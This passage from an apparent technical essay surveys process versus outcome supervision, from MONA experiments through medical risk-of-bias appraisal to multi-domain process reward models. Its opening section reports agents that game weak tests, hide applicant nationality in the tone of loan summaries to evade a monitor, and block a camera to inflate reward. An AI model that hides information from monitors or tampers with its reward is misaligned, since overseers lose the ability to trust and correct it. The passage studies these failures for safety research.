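| Loan applications | Rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan | The agent hides its reasoning from a monitor |
| Camera Dropbox | Pushes a box into a hole watched by a camera | The agent tampers with the source of its reward |

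In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

In the test-driven development task, a model judge scored whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose the task is to detect prime numbers, and the agent writes tests for 2, 3, 5 and 7. All four are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them. Ordinary training led the agent to write tests of this kind, and its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better programs, with a lower measured reward. The pattern held over ten runs. However, the researchers had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and this may have affected how it learned.

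In the synthetic loan data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent made its decision from the rewritten application alone, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in it. Agents from ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, because they had learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten application. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, one agent praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income.

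To confirm this, the researchers swapped nationalities and left everything else unchanged. The ordinarily trained agents performed much worse, while the MONA agents performed about the same. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the encoding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded it.

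Camera Dropbox is a simple grid game without a language model. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. The agent can use one box to block the camera's view, then push in both boxes and nearly double its reward. Agents that counted rewards far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, agents had to look further ahead to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate look-ahead distance gave good performance without hacking. However, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a real overseer would seldom have.

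### Why rollout estimates bring the hack back

Another loan experiment tested what happens when the approval score depends on outcomes. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and scored it by the success of the resulting decision, instead of asking a model to rate it. The hack returned, as the agent learned to write positive or negative summaries according to nationality and the fixed model responded to the tone.

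This is essentially a rollout estimate. Rollouts count as process supervision in the sense used so far, but they defeat the purpose of MONA. Yuan and colleagues' games come closer to serving that purpose because a solver scores each move separately.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In test-driven development, the agent could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, as some of the SWE-bench patches did. MONA also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would have understood. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

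### What counts as the process

An earlier essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, explains a very similar proposal by Holden Karnofsky. An AI system thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes an action, such as sending an email. People audit a small share of these proposals before the actions are carried out. Their verdict is used to train only the thinking since the previous action, so the AI is never trained on the real-world consequences of what it does.

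A system could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and still qualify, as long as it had no outside contact during that time. "Process" here means the sequence of actions, whereas Lightman and colleagues use it to mean the reasoning in the trace. Byrnes at first thought the name was almost a trick, because each proposed action is itself the outcome of a hidden process. Training that puts pressure on the private reasoning raises separate problems.

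Byrnes concludes that the proposal does solve one problem. With ordinary training, a system might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to do this more often. This can't happen if consequences never affect training. The system will still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, perhaps enough to mislead the auditors, but he considers that much less dangerous.

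Byrnes is more pessimistic about the rest. He argues that training a system to think well in private also trains it to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors, and that it might use those abilities for unintended goals. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding bad outcomes. Byrnes also suspects that a powerful system under these restrictions might be unable to do anything important. Both objections depend on his expectation that future AI will learn somewhat like the human brain, and he says they may not apply to language models.

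### Testing for safety

An experiment on accuracy needs reliable answers and room for improvement, and it is informative even if outcome supervision does as well as process supervision. An experiment on safety also needs a known way for outcome training to go wrong. If nationality had not helped predict the right loan decision, both kinds of agent would probably have ignored it, and the experiment could not have shown that MONA prevents anything.

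The failure has to earn a higher measured reward than good behaviour, and the agent has to be able to find it during training. The researchers also need another measure that detects the failure, such as the separate tests or the swapped nationalities. Designing a domain to meet these conditions makes the comparison clear, but it doesn't show how often outcome training would go wrong in ordinary work.

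Existing coding tasks could provide more natural examples, since audits have already found tests that accept wrong patches. But most of those exploits are a single patch, so they would test the overseer's judgement more than MONA. The copied GitHub solutions look more suitable because they take at least two steps, with the agent first finding the official fix and then submitting it. Ordinary training on test results would reinforce both steps, whereas an overseer who saw the agent open the fix could refuse to approve the first step.

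## Appraising medical trials by published rules

Medicine has published rules for judging how far to trust a clinical trial, whereas no published standard covers which file a coding agent should open next. A *systematic review* gathers the trials on a question and combines their results. Reviewers first assess each trial's *risk of bias*, the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported the trial pushed its result away from the truth. They answer fixed questions about the trial, then use the published rules to convert the answers into a verdict of low, moderate or high risk.

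A program can apply these rules without error, as it can in formal logic. But the answers it applies them to come from reading a paper, and two careful readers may answer differently.

### Repairing the step that failed

Ought's essay on process supervision used the appraisal of trials as an example, and the organisation soon tried it. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) wrote programs that answer a question about a paper through several calls to a language model. They ran each program on papers for which the correct answer was known, read the record of the calls behind each wrong answer, changed the step that had failed, and ran the program again.

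The starting program had two steps: a small model picked the most relevant paragraph, and a larger one, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, answered the question from that paragraph alone. When asked whether a trial had used a placebo, the program was wrong about 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used one, but the first step had missed the clearest passage about it each time. The researchers then applied the question to every paragraph and combined the answers, after which the program was wrong about only one trial.

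The second task was to trace participants through a trial by identifying the experiments in the paper, the groups in each experiment, and how well each group kept to its treatment. Most errors about keeping to treatment again came from missing the relevant passages. But even when the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy reached only 77%, so the answering step needed improvement too. Examples of expert answers helped, partly because they showed that an answer should include any figures given. The third task, answering questions about research papers on language processing, tested whether the same changes worked in another field.

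| Task | Test answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

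The records also showed that one step contributed almost nothing. The researchers had added a chain of questions, modelled on their own reasoning, about whether any group looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. Whenever the model found a possible placebo group, it also answered that participants might have been able to tell, so it never reached a conclusion. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% of the trials right, although it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases.

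This is process supervision in Ought's broad sense, since people inspected and corrected individual steps. But the final programs did not depend on training a model with step scores, so the results are not evidence about rewarding steps. The researchers also always knew the right answer, so the results are good evidence only that visible steps help people find faults when they already know which answers are wrong.

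### From answers to a verdict

The standard tool for assessing risk of bias comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) introduced the current version, which covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each area, reviewers answer a few fairly factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm then converts the answers into a proposed verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

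*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) implements a simplified version of such rules as a program. For randomisation, the program checks four questions in order and stops at the first answer that determines the verdict.

| Question | Answer that settles the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report how the trial randomised patients? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method truly random? | No | High |
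| Could anyone predict the next assignment? | Yes | Moderate |
| Did the groups probably differ at the start? | Yes | High |
| – | None of the above | Low |

Suppose a trial gave the new drug to every second patient who arrived. The paper reports the method, so the program moves on to the second question. Alternating patients is not random, so the trial is rated high risk. A trial that used an unpredictable computer-generated list and ended up with similar groups would pass all four questions and be rated low risk.

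The program can apply the rules perfectly and still give odd verdicts, because the rules themselves are not quite sensible. If the groups differed, the verdict is high when the sequence was unpredictable but only moderate when it was predictable, because in that case the program stops at the third question.

Answering the questions takes judgement. If the report of a large trial run by an experienced unit doesn't describe the randomisation, perhaps because the journal limits article length, Sterne and colleagues advise answering "probably yes" instead of "no information" when asked whether the sequence was random. A program that looked only for a description of the method would get this wrong. Reviewers can also override the proposed verdict if they give a reason.

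### Rewarding each answer

Pronesti and colleagues based a reinforcement learning method, called Verifiable Process Reward Models (VPRMs), on their rules. Despite the name, the step checker is a program, not a trained model. The language model reads a paper and works through the questions for one category of bias. For each question it writes its reasoning and an answer from a fixed list, and after the last question it gives a verdict. The program compares the questions, answers and verdict with a reference but ignores the reasoning.

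For a trace with T steps, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w_t^{n}s_t^{n}+w_t^{l}s_t^{l}\right)+r_{\text{label}}$$

Here $s_t^{n}$ measures whether the model's question at step t is right, $s_t^{l}$ measures whether its answer is right, and the two $w$ terms are fixed weights. The last term rewards the right verdict.

A model appraising the trial that alternated patients might say that the method was random and unpredictable but that the groups probably differed at the start. Its verdict would still be high risk, which is correct, so an outcome reward would give it full marks. If each question and each answer were worth half a point and the verdict one point, the VPRM reward would give it 3.5 out of 5: two points for asking the four questions, half a point for noticing that the paper reported a method, and one for the verdict.

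The paper also proves that GRPO will favour correct traces on average. If correct traces earn $\mu_c$ on average, incorrect ones earn $\mu_i$, and a share p of traces are correct, then a correct trace exceeds the group's average by

$$\mu_c-\left(p\mu_c+(1-p)\mu_i\right)=(1-p)(\mu_c-\mu_i)$$

This is positive whenever $\mu_c > \mu_i$. But the proof assumes that correct traces score higher, and whether they do depends on the quality of the reference answers.

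The main training set had 2,651 examples from Cochrane reviews, each pairing the full text of a trial with the reviewers' verdict on one category of bias. Another 774 came from RoBBR, an existing benchmark. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on three sets of trials, CochraneForest and two from RoBBR. The scores below are *macro-F1*, which is calculated by finding F1 (the combination of precision and recall used in the access-control study) for each risk level and averaging the results, so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

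| Macro-F1 | CochraneForest (1,846 examples) | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews (906) | RoBBR, other reviews (2,489) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 31.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no training | 49.8 | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| Outcome reward | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. Step rewards added 6.5 points on CochraneForest, the figure in the paper's abstract, but only 0.5 and 2.1 on the RoBBR sets. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gains could be noise. However, step rewards also added 1.7 to 3.5 points on all three sets with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so a small benefit seems likely.

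Step rewards alone raised macro-F1 on CochraneForest only slightly, from the untrained model's 31.6 to 35.3. This is surprising, since correct answers to the questions should lead to the correct verdict. A likely reason is that the prompt listed the questions and possible answers but not the rules for combining them, so the model needed the outcome reward to learn those rules. Having a program apply the rules to the model's answers would have been a better test of process supervision for tasks where nobody knows the right verdict.

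### Who wrote the reference answers

Pronesti and colleagues describe their checker as deterministic, and it does always give the same result when comparing the same two answers. But a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the reference answers for the steps, and Cochrane reviewers supplied only the final verdicts. The checker can therefore show whether an answer matches the reference, but not whether it is true of the trial.

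Llama's prompt also gave the reviewers' verdict and asked for a structured trace to justify it. If a paper was ambiguous, this favoured answers that fitted the verdict. When Llama had to reach its own verdicts on CochraneForest, they followed from its answers only 50.7% of the time.

Two master's students in language processing checked the labels by reading 20 randomly chosen traces alongside the papers. They judged every trace coherent, every step valid and 96.7% of the answers correct. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 14% of all traces were incoherent, a random sample of 20 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The students were familiar with the task but were not medical reviewers, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to produce one independently.

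Imperfect labels can still help training, because differences in the steps provide a signal even when every verdict in a GRPO group is right. So the gain on CochraneForest doesn't prove that the labels were accurate.

The researchers also compared their method with two learned step checkers, again on CochraneForest and with the outcome reward included. The checkers were Med-PRM, a process reward model for general medical reasoning that Yun and colleagues released in 2025, and a version of GPT-OSS prompted to judge each step.

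| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Outcome and GPT-OSS as judge | 78.2% | 56.1 |
| Outcome and Med-PRM | 76.8% | 53.4 |
| Outcome and reference answers (VPRM) | 87.9% | 76.7 |

The paper says the learned checkers substantially improved on outcome-only training, but its results show that they made the model worse. Neither checker was built to assess risk of bias, which may explain part of the failure. The comparison also favours the VPRM, because the VPRM's reference answers contain information from the reviewers' verdicts. A fairer test would give the judge the same reference answers, or replace Llama's answers with answers written by human reviewers. RoB 2 forms already have space for reviewers to record and justify each answer.

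### Whether the verdict follows from the answers

Researchers can also use the rules to test whether a trace is self-consistent. Pronesti and colleagues call a trace *coherent* if applying the rules to the model's own answers gives the same verdict as the model, even if every answer is wrong.

The model trained with step rewards was coherent on 89.5% of the CochraneForest examples, compared with 36% to 51% for three much larger untrained models. But the paper gives no coherence figure for the model trained on outcomes alone, so it is unclear how much the step rewards contributed. Kim and colleagues did make that comparison in the chess experiment, where outcome training reduced consistency and step rewards restored it.

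The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that 75.0% of examples were both coherent and correct. Even if the 10.5% that were incoherent all had the right verdict, accuracy would be 85.5%, but the paper reports 87.9%. The accuracy and coherence figures may come from different sets of sampled responses.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues), a benchmark published in September 2026, applied the same idea to ten models without training them. Its main test used 626 expert assessments from 201 trials and had models answer all 22 RoB 2 questions for each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always recognised which questions did not apply. Its verdict for a single area followed from its answers 87.6% of the time, and its overall verdict followed from its verdicts for the five areas 99.6% of the time. But only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent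 from start to finish. The figure was 23.8% for GPT 5.1 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B.

Huang and colleagues describe this as a catastrophic compounding of errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of it comes from one area, departures from the intended treatment, where the model's verdicts followed from its answers only 58.5% of the time. Multiplying the rates for all five areas gives 47%, close to the 46.8% of assessments in which all five verdicts were consistent with the answers. Without that area, the product would be 81%.

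The benchmark's rules may also be at fault. In one example from this area, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that this had caused no departures from the plan, and that the analysis was appropriate. It judged the risk of bias to be low, which the benchmark counted as an error because its rules gave "some concerns". RoB 2 assesses whether departures from the intended treatment caused bias in unblinded trials, and none of these answers suggests that they did, so the model's verdict looks at least as reasonable as the benchmark's.

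In another example, the model found some concerns in four areas and judged the trial to be at high risk overall. The benchmark marked this wrong because its rule was that the overall verdict should match the rating of the worst area. However, Sterne and colleagues explicitly allow reviewers to raise the overall verdict to high when several areas cause concern.

Huang and colleagues also had a program apply the rules to each model's answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the resulting verdicts matched the experts' 70.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the model's own verdicts. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 58.4% and 34.9%. Weaker models would plausibly benefit more from this approach. But another analysis in the paper implies that Gemini's own verdicts were right much more often than the ones derived by rule, so the size and even the direction of the effect on Gemini are uncertain. Even with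 the rules applied without error, nearly 30% of the verdicts derived from Gemini's answers disagreed with the experts'.

### Right verdicts from the wrong sentences

The second part of the benchmark tests whether models can find the evidence for a verdict. It uses Cochrane's original tool, for which reviewers quoted the sentences that justified each judgement. A model reads a short passage, lists the sentences that matter and gives a verdict. Huang and colleagues call a correct verdict a "blind guess" if the overlap between the model's sentences and the expert's is below 0.8. Overlap is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

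By this measure, 32% to 48% of responses were blind guesses, depending on the model. But the 0.8 threshold is very strict. If the expert quoted one sentence and the model listed that sentence and one other, the overlap is only 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 46% to 3%, so the model had found at least some of the evidence in most of its "blind guesses".

The expert's quotation can also be a poor reference. For one passage on the risk of bias from missing outcome data, the model chose two sentences, including one about how the researchers had filled in missing data with estimates. The expert's sentence was only about the trial's plan to recruit 256 patients. The benchmark counted the model's verdict as a blind guess, although the model's evidence was more relevant to the question than the expert's.

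### How far reviewers agree

All of these experiments treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, but reviewers often disagree with each other. Studies usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two reviewers agree on 70% of trials and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

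In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four reviewers independently applied RoB 2 to results from 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall verdict was low, with a kappa of 0.16. The table compares their agreement in each area with the consistency of Gemini 3.1 Pro from the 2026 benchmark.

| Area of RoB 2 | Agreement among reviewers (kappa) | Gemini's verdict follows from its answers |
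|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.45 | 95.1% |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 0.04 | 58.5% |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 | 87.9% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.22 to 0.30 | 97.5% |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 | 99.1% |

The kappa of 0.04 is for reviews of the effect of assigning patients to a treatment. For reviews of the effect of following the treatment, kappa was 0.21. The same area had the lowest agreement for both kinds of review. If reviewers can barely agree about that area, a mismatch there between a model and an expert is weak evidence that the model reasoned badly.

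Reviewers also agree more about some questions than others under the original tool. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared how Cochrane authors and outside reviewers judged trials of physical therapy. Kappa was 0.02 for the overall verdict but 0.62 for how the trial generated its random sequence. Many of the disagreements were about whether a trial's risk of bias was high or just unclear.

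More detailed instructions can improve agreement between reviewers. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) studied four reviewers working on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a first exercise, kappa for the overall verdict was −0.15, worse than chance. The team then wrote instructions for answering each question in that review. Kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials afterwards and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The exercise and the instructions took about 40 hours of work. A researcher who wants reliable step labels could do the same, although instructions written for one medical question may not suit another.

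Disagreement among reviewers also makes the highest score in the VPRM experiment look a little suspicious. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* examined trials assessed in more than one review. Reviewers agreed 90% of the time on whether trials had concealed upcoming assignments and 85% on random sequences, but only 62% on missing outcome data. The trained model matched the reviewers on 87.9% of CochraneForest examples, averaged over all categories, so it may have learned the reviewers' habits or features of the dataset as well as how to appraise a trial. Its accuracy on the two RoBBR sets, 65.2% and 60.7%, may better indicate how it would do on unfamiliar reviews.

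Randomisation therefore seems a better domain for testing step rewards than risk of bias as a whole. Its questions are more factual, and independent reviewers agree about them more often. It also requires less of the judgement that makes assessing bias difficult.

### Rules in other professions

Tax codes, accounting standards and clinical guidelines also contain rules that turn facts into a verdict. To decide whether a contract is a lease, for example, an accountant asks whether it covers a particular asset and whether the customer controls how that asset is used. A program could combine the answers, but someone would have to read the contract to supply them.

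Med-PRM and Fin-PRM are process reward models for professional work in medicine and finance. Their scores can be wrong in ways that a program applying a published rule would avoid. Med-PRM's poor result on risk of bias also suggests that training on a profession's general reasoning is no substitute for the rules of a particular task.

Pronesti and colleagues tested their method only on risk of bias and acknowledge that it may not suit tasks without well-defined steps. Law and accounting have plenty of written rules, but a fair test there would need professionals to record their answers to each question before they know the verdict. Otherwise, the step labels could have the same weakness as Llama's.

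## Questions across many academic and professional subjects

Published rules turn a reviewer's answers about a medical trial into a verdict, but most questions in law, biology, philosophy or economics have no such rules. Researchers who want process supervision to cover these subjects have mostly given up exact checking. They use exam questions, usually multiple-choice, so that a program can still mark the final answer, and a model judge labels the steps. (Training on formal logic and hoping for transfer is another option, but its gains outside mathematics were uneven.)

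### Labelling steps in 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of labelled step-by-step solutions to questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions. The researchers discarded solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, leaving 84,098. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. It found no bad steps in 36,935 solutions and at least one in each of the other 47,163.

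Under the judge's instructions, a step is bad if it is false or irrelevant, leads nowhere, takes a lot of effort to verify, or contradicts the reference answer, which the judge could see. The labels therefore mix validity with promise, as the "major mistake" labels of Uesato and colleagues did.

To test the labels, the researchers read one approved solution and two rejected ones for each of 30 questions. They agreed with 83% of the approvals and 70% of the rejections, and estimated that about 75% of the solutions in the whole dataset have correct labels. They estimated around 80% for PRM800K, the human-labelled mathematics dataset.

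When the judge had neither the reference answer nor the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the approved solutions fell from 83% to 7%. The researchers had accepted about 25 of those 30 solutions, so the judge must now have rejected nearly all of them. Because the test removed both aids at once, it can't show which mattered more, but any reliance on the reference answer would be a problem in the domains Ought had in mind.

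### A step on which lawyers could differ

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dataset and prints one of its legal questions. In it, a car has hit a man who says he was in a crosswalk. The driver calls a neighbour to testify. She has often watched the man over the years and says that he "always crosses the street outside the crosswalk". Should the court admit her testimony?

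American courts generally allow evidence of a habit to show what somebody did on a particular occasion, but not evidence that he is a careless person. The model's solution has four steps:

| Step | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| The testimony is about the man's habit and is relevant | The facts in the question |
| Habit evidence can show that a person acted in line with the habit | A source for the rule |
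| The neighbour's testimony is habit evidence | A judgement about what counts as a habit |
| The answer is G (admit it as evidence of habit) | The answer key |

Two competent lawyers could disagree about the third step without either making a mistake. One might accept it because the neighbour describes the same behaviour on the same street for years, without exception. The other might object that she saw only some of his crossings and never said how many, and that a court should want better proof of regularity.

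The model judge's output in the example also included doubt about whether "frequently" was enough and a note that some jurisdictions require more, but the judge accepted the step. It had misread the question, in which "frequently" describes how often the neighbour watched the man, not how often he crossed in the wrong place. The dataset uses the answer key to settle the dispute. If the key had excluded the testimony, the labelling instructions would have required the opposite label for the same step.

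The second step raises a different problem because it is a factual claim that the judge can check only against its memory. Under its instructions, the judge must mark a step as bad if checking it would require an obscure reference. A true claim about a little-known case therefore gets the same label as an invented one. This may be reasonable for exam questions, but real legal research includes finding obscure references.

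A judge can also state a fact correctly and still miss a solution's error about it. Another question asks whether a shopper must warn a stranger about a falling display case. The solution correctly concludes that she need not, but it claims that Good Samaritan laws protect people who fail to help, when they actually protect people who do help. The judge stated the law correctly but missed the error and approved the solution. Lee and colleagues kept the solution as a training example for an outcome model because its final answer was right, so it is a false positive in the training data.

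### Which subjects gained

Zeng and colleagues created VersaPRM by taking a PRM they had trained only on PRM800K and training it further on their new labels. To compare the two PRMs, they held a vote among 16 solutions to each test question, weighting each solution by its lowest step score.

| Subject | Training questions | Simple majority vote | Mathematics PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
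| Law | 500 | 35.9% | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| Chemistry | 500 | 58.7% | 60.5% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 500 | 62.4% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| Philosophy | 199 | 44.8% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| Biology | 417 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Economics | 500 | 62.0% | 62.4% | 64.3% |
| Health | 456 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| History | 81 | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |
| All 14 | 5,750 | 57.2% | 58.2% | 61.2% |

The mathematics PRM was of little use outside mathematics and the physical sciences. Four mathematics PRMs from other groups did even worse. In the subjects furthest from mathematics, they improved on a majority vote by less than half a point. The experiments on programming were more encouraging. A mathematics PRM did as well there as one trained on code, perhaps because programming is more like mathematics than history is.

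History gained least from the new data, scoring 0.8 points higher than with the mathematics PRM, or about one more question in the test set of 150. It also had the fewest training questions, but that cannot fully explain the small gain, because health had 456 training questions and gained only 1.0 point, while philosophy had 199 and gained 3.8. Law gained most, which is surprising because its steps are so hard to check. One possible reason is that legal exam questions supply the facts and require the model to apply a rule, whereas a history question may depend on whether the model knows a particular fact.

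Some of the improvement could have come from practice with the format of MMLU-Pro. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on the mathematics questions alone and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on all subjects did better, even on mathematics, so the variety of subjects seems to matter.

The VersaPRM paper also reports that VersaPRM slightly improved on majority voting for law solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. But the paper never compares VersaPRM with an outcome reward model trained on the same solutions. VersaPRM may simply have learned more law from the answer key, which an outcome reward model could also do.

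### Outcome models catch up

Lee and colleagues made the missing comparison by training four reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Two gave their scores directly, as most of the reward models discussed so far do. The other two, called *generative*, wrote out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. The generative PRM gave a verdict on each step until it found an error, while the generative ORM judged only the whole solution. Each model then chose among 16 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions.

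| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

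The ordinary ORM and PRM performed almost equally, and the generative ORM was the best selector for every model. It was also over 100 times slower than the ordinary reward models because it wrote ten separate checks of each solution. The paper calls the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is a little harsh, since it beat both ordinary models on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama.

In mathematics, the same researchers found the usual result that the ordinary PRM outperformed the ordinary ORM. But the labels for mathematics differed from those for the other subjects. The mathematics PRM learned from human labels, and the mathematics ORM learned whether people had accepted every step, not whether the final answer was right. In the other subjects, a model judge labelled the steps and the ORM learned from final answers. The subject is therefore only one of several differences between the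 two comparisons.

Multiple-choice questions also make these scores harder to interpret. If a model knows the answers to 30% of the law questions and guesses the rest at random among ten options, it will get 37% right, and about a fifth of those right answers will be luck. At least one of Llama 3.1 8B's 16 solutions was right for 86% of the questions, but 16 random guesses would include the right option 81% of the time, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how often the model reasoned well.

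As in mathematics, lucky answers count as correct in best-of-N selection, and nobody read the selected solutions to check their reasoning. The results are good evidence that step labels of this quality don't help select right answers, but they don't show whether a PRM would select better reasoning.

### Testing the explanation

Lee and colleagues blame two things for the weak results of PRMs: errors that accumulate over long traces, and noisy labels.

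The first explanation has a mathematical argument behind it. Multiplying step scores is the same as adding their logarithms, so the errors add up as well. If Δ is the error in the logarithm of the combined score and T is the number of steps, then under the paper's assumptions

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

Here σ² is the average variance of the random error per step, and 2kρ accounts for errors on nearby steps that partly cancel. A PRM's squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the trace's length.

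For ORMs, the paper derives a limit that does not depend on trace length, but only by assuming that their random error has such a limit. An ORM whose random error kept growing with trace length would violate this assumption. The argument therefore shows how PRMs could fail on long traces, but not that ORMs would do better. The main experiments also used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, although this choice made little difference to the results.

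The data only partly support the explanation. As traces got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. But this test counted a solution as approved if it scored above 0.5, and the lowest step score tends to fall below any fixed cut-off as steps are added. Choosing among solutions to the same question depends only on their ranking, so this should affect it less.

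The ordinary PRM's advantage over a majority vote was almost unrelated to the average length of traces in a subject (a correlation of −0.06). The generative PRM's advantage tended to be smaller in subjects with longer traces (−0.61). The two ORMs had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, but with only 14 subjects, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues also tested the reward models on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The PRMs tended to reject these, which the researchers interpret as a failure to recognise that the model had recovered from its mistake. Some of the solutions may contain a real correction. But a PRM is supposed to reject solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the test doesn't separate the two cases.

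To test the second explanation, the researchers flipped step labels in PRM800K. The ordinary PRM got much worse, but the generative PRM was fairly robust, so they instead attributed its poor results to how they had prepared its training data. A larger model wrote sample checks, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. For the generative PRM, the verdicts had to match at every step up to the first error, which is harder on long traces, so it was trained on few of them. The researchers kept only 28% of its traces overall, compared with 51% for the generative ORM, and only 13.5% in engineering.

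If noisy labels or missing long traces were the main problem, fixing them should have helped a lot. The researchers tried both on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Correct answers, best of 16 |
|---|---|
| ORM | 65.4% |
| PRM | 65.6% |
| PRM, steps relabelled by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.6% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% |
| Generative PRM, steps relabelled | 64.8% |
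| Generative PRM, looser filter | 64.8% |

Relabelling put the ordinary PRM about a point ahead of the ORM, so label quality probably matters somewhat. But each repair closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two generative models, leaving most of the generative ORM's lead unexplained. The looser filter was only a partial test because it removed about a third of the mismatch in trace length, and nobody checked that Gemini's labels were better than the originals.

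*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a PRM to score whether each step follows coherently from the ones before, rather than whether its facts are correct. It reports consistent improvements outside mathematics. Coherence should be easier to judge than truth in an unfamiliar subject, but a coherent argument can still rest on a law that doesn't exist.

### Written checks learned from mathematics

The generative PRM in that comparison follows the design of ThinkPRM, which Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues trained on mathematics alone (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025). A reasoning model wrote long checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels. These covered only about 8,000 step labels. The researchers compared ThinkPRM with an ordinary PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels.

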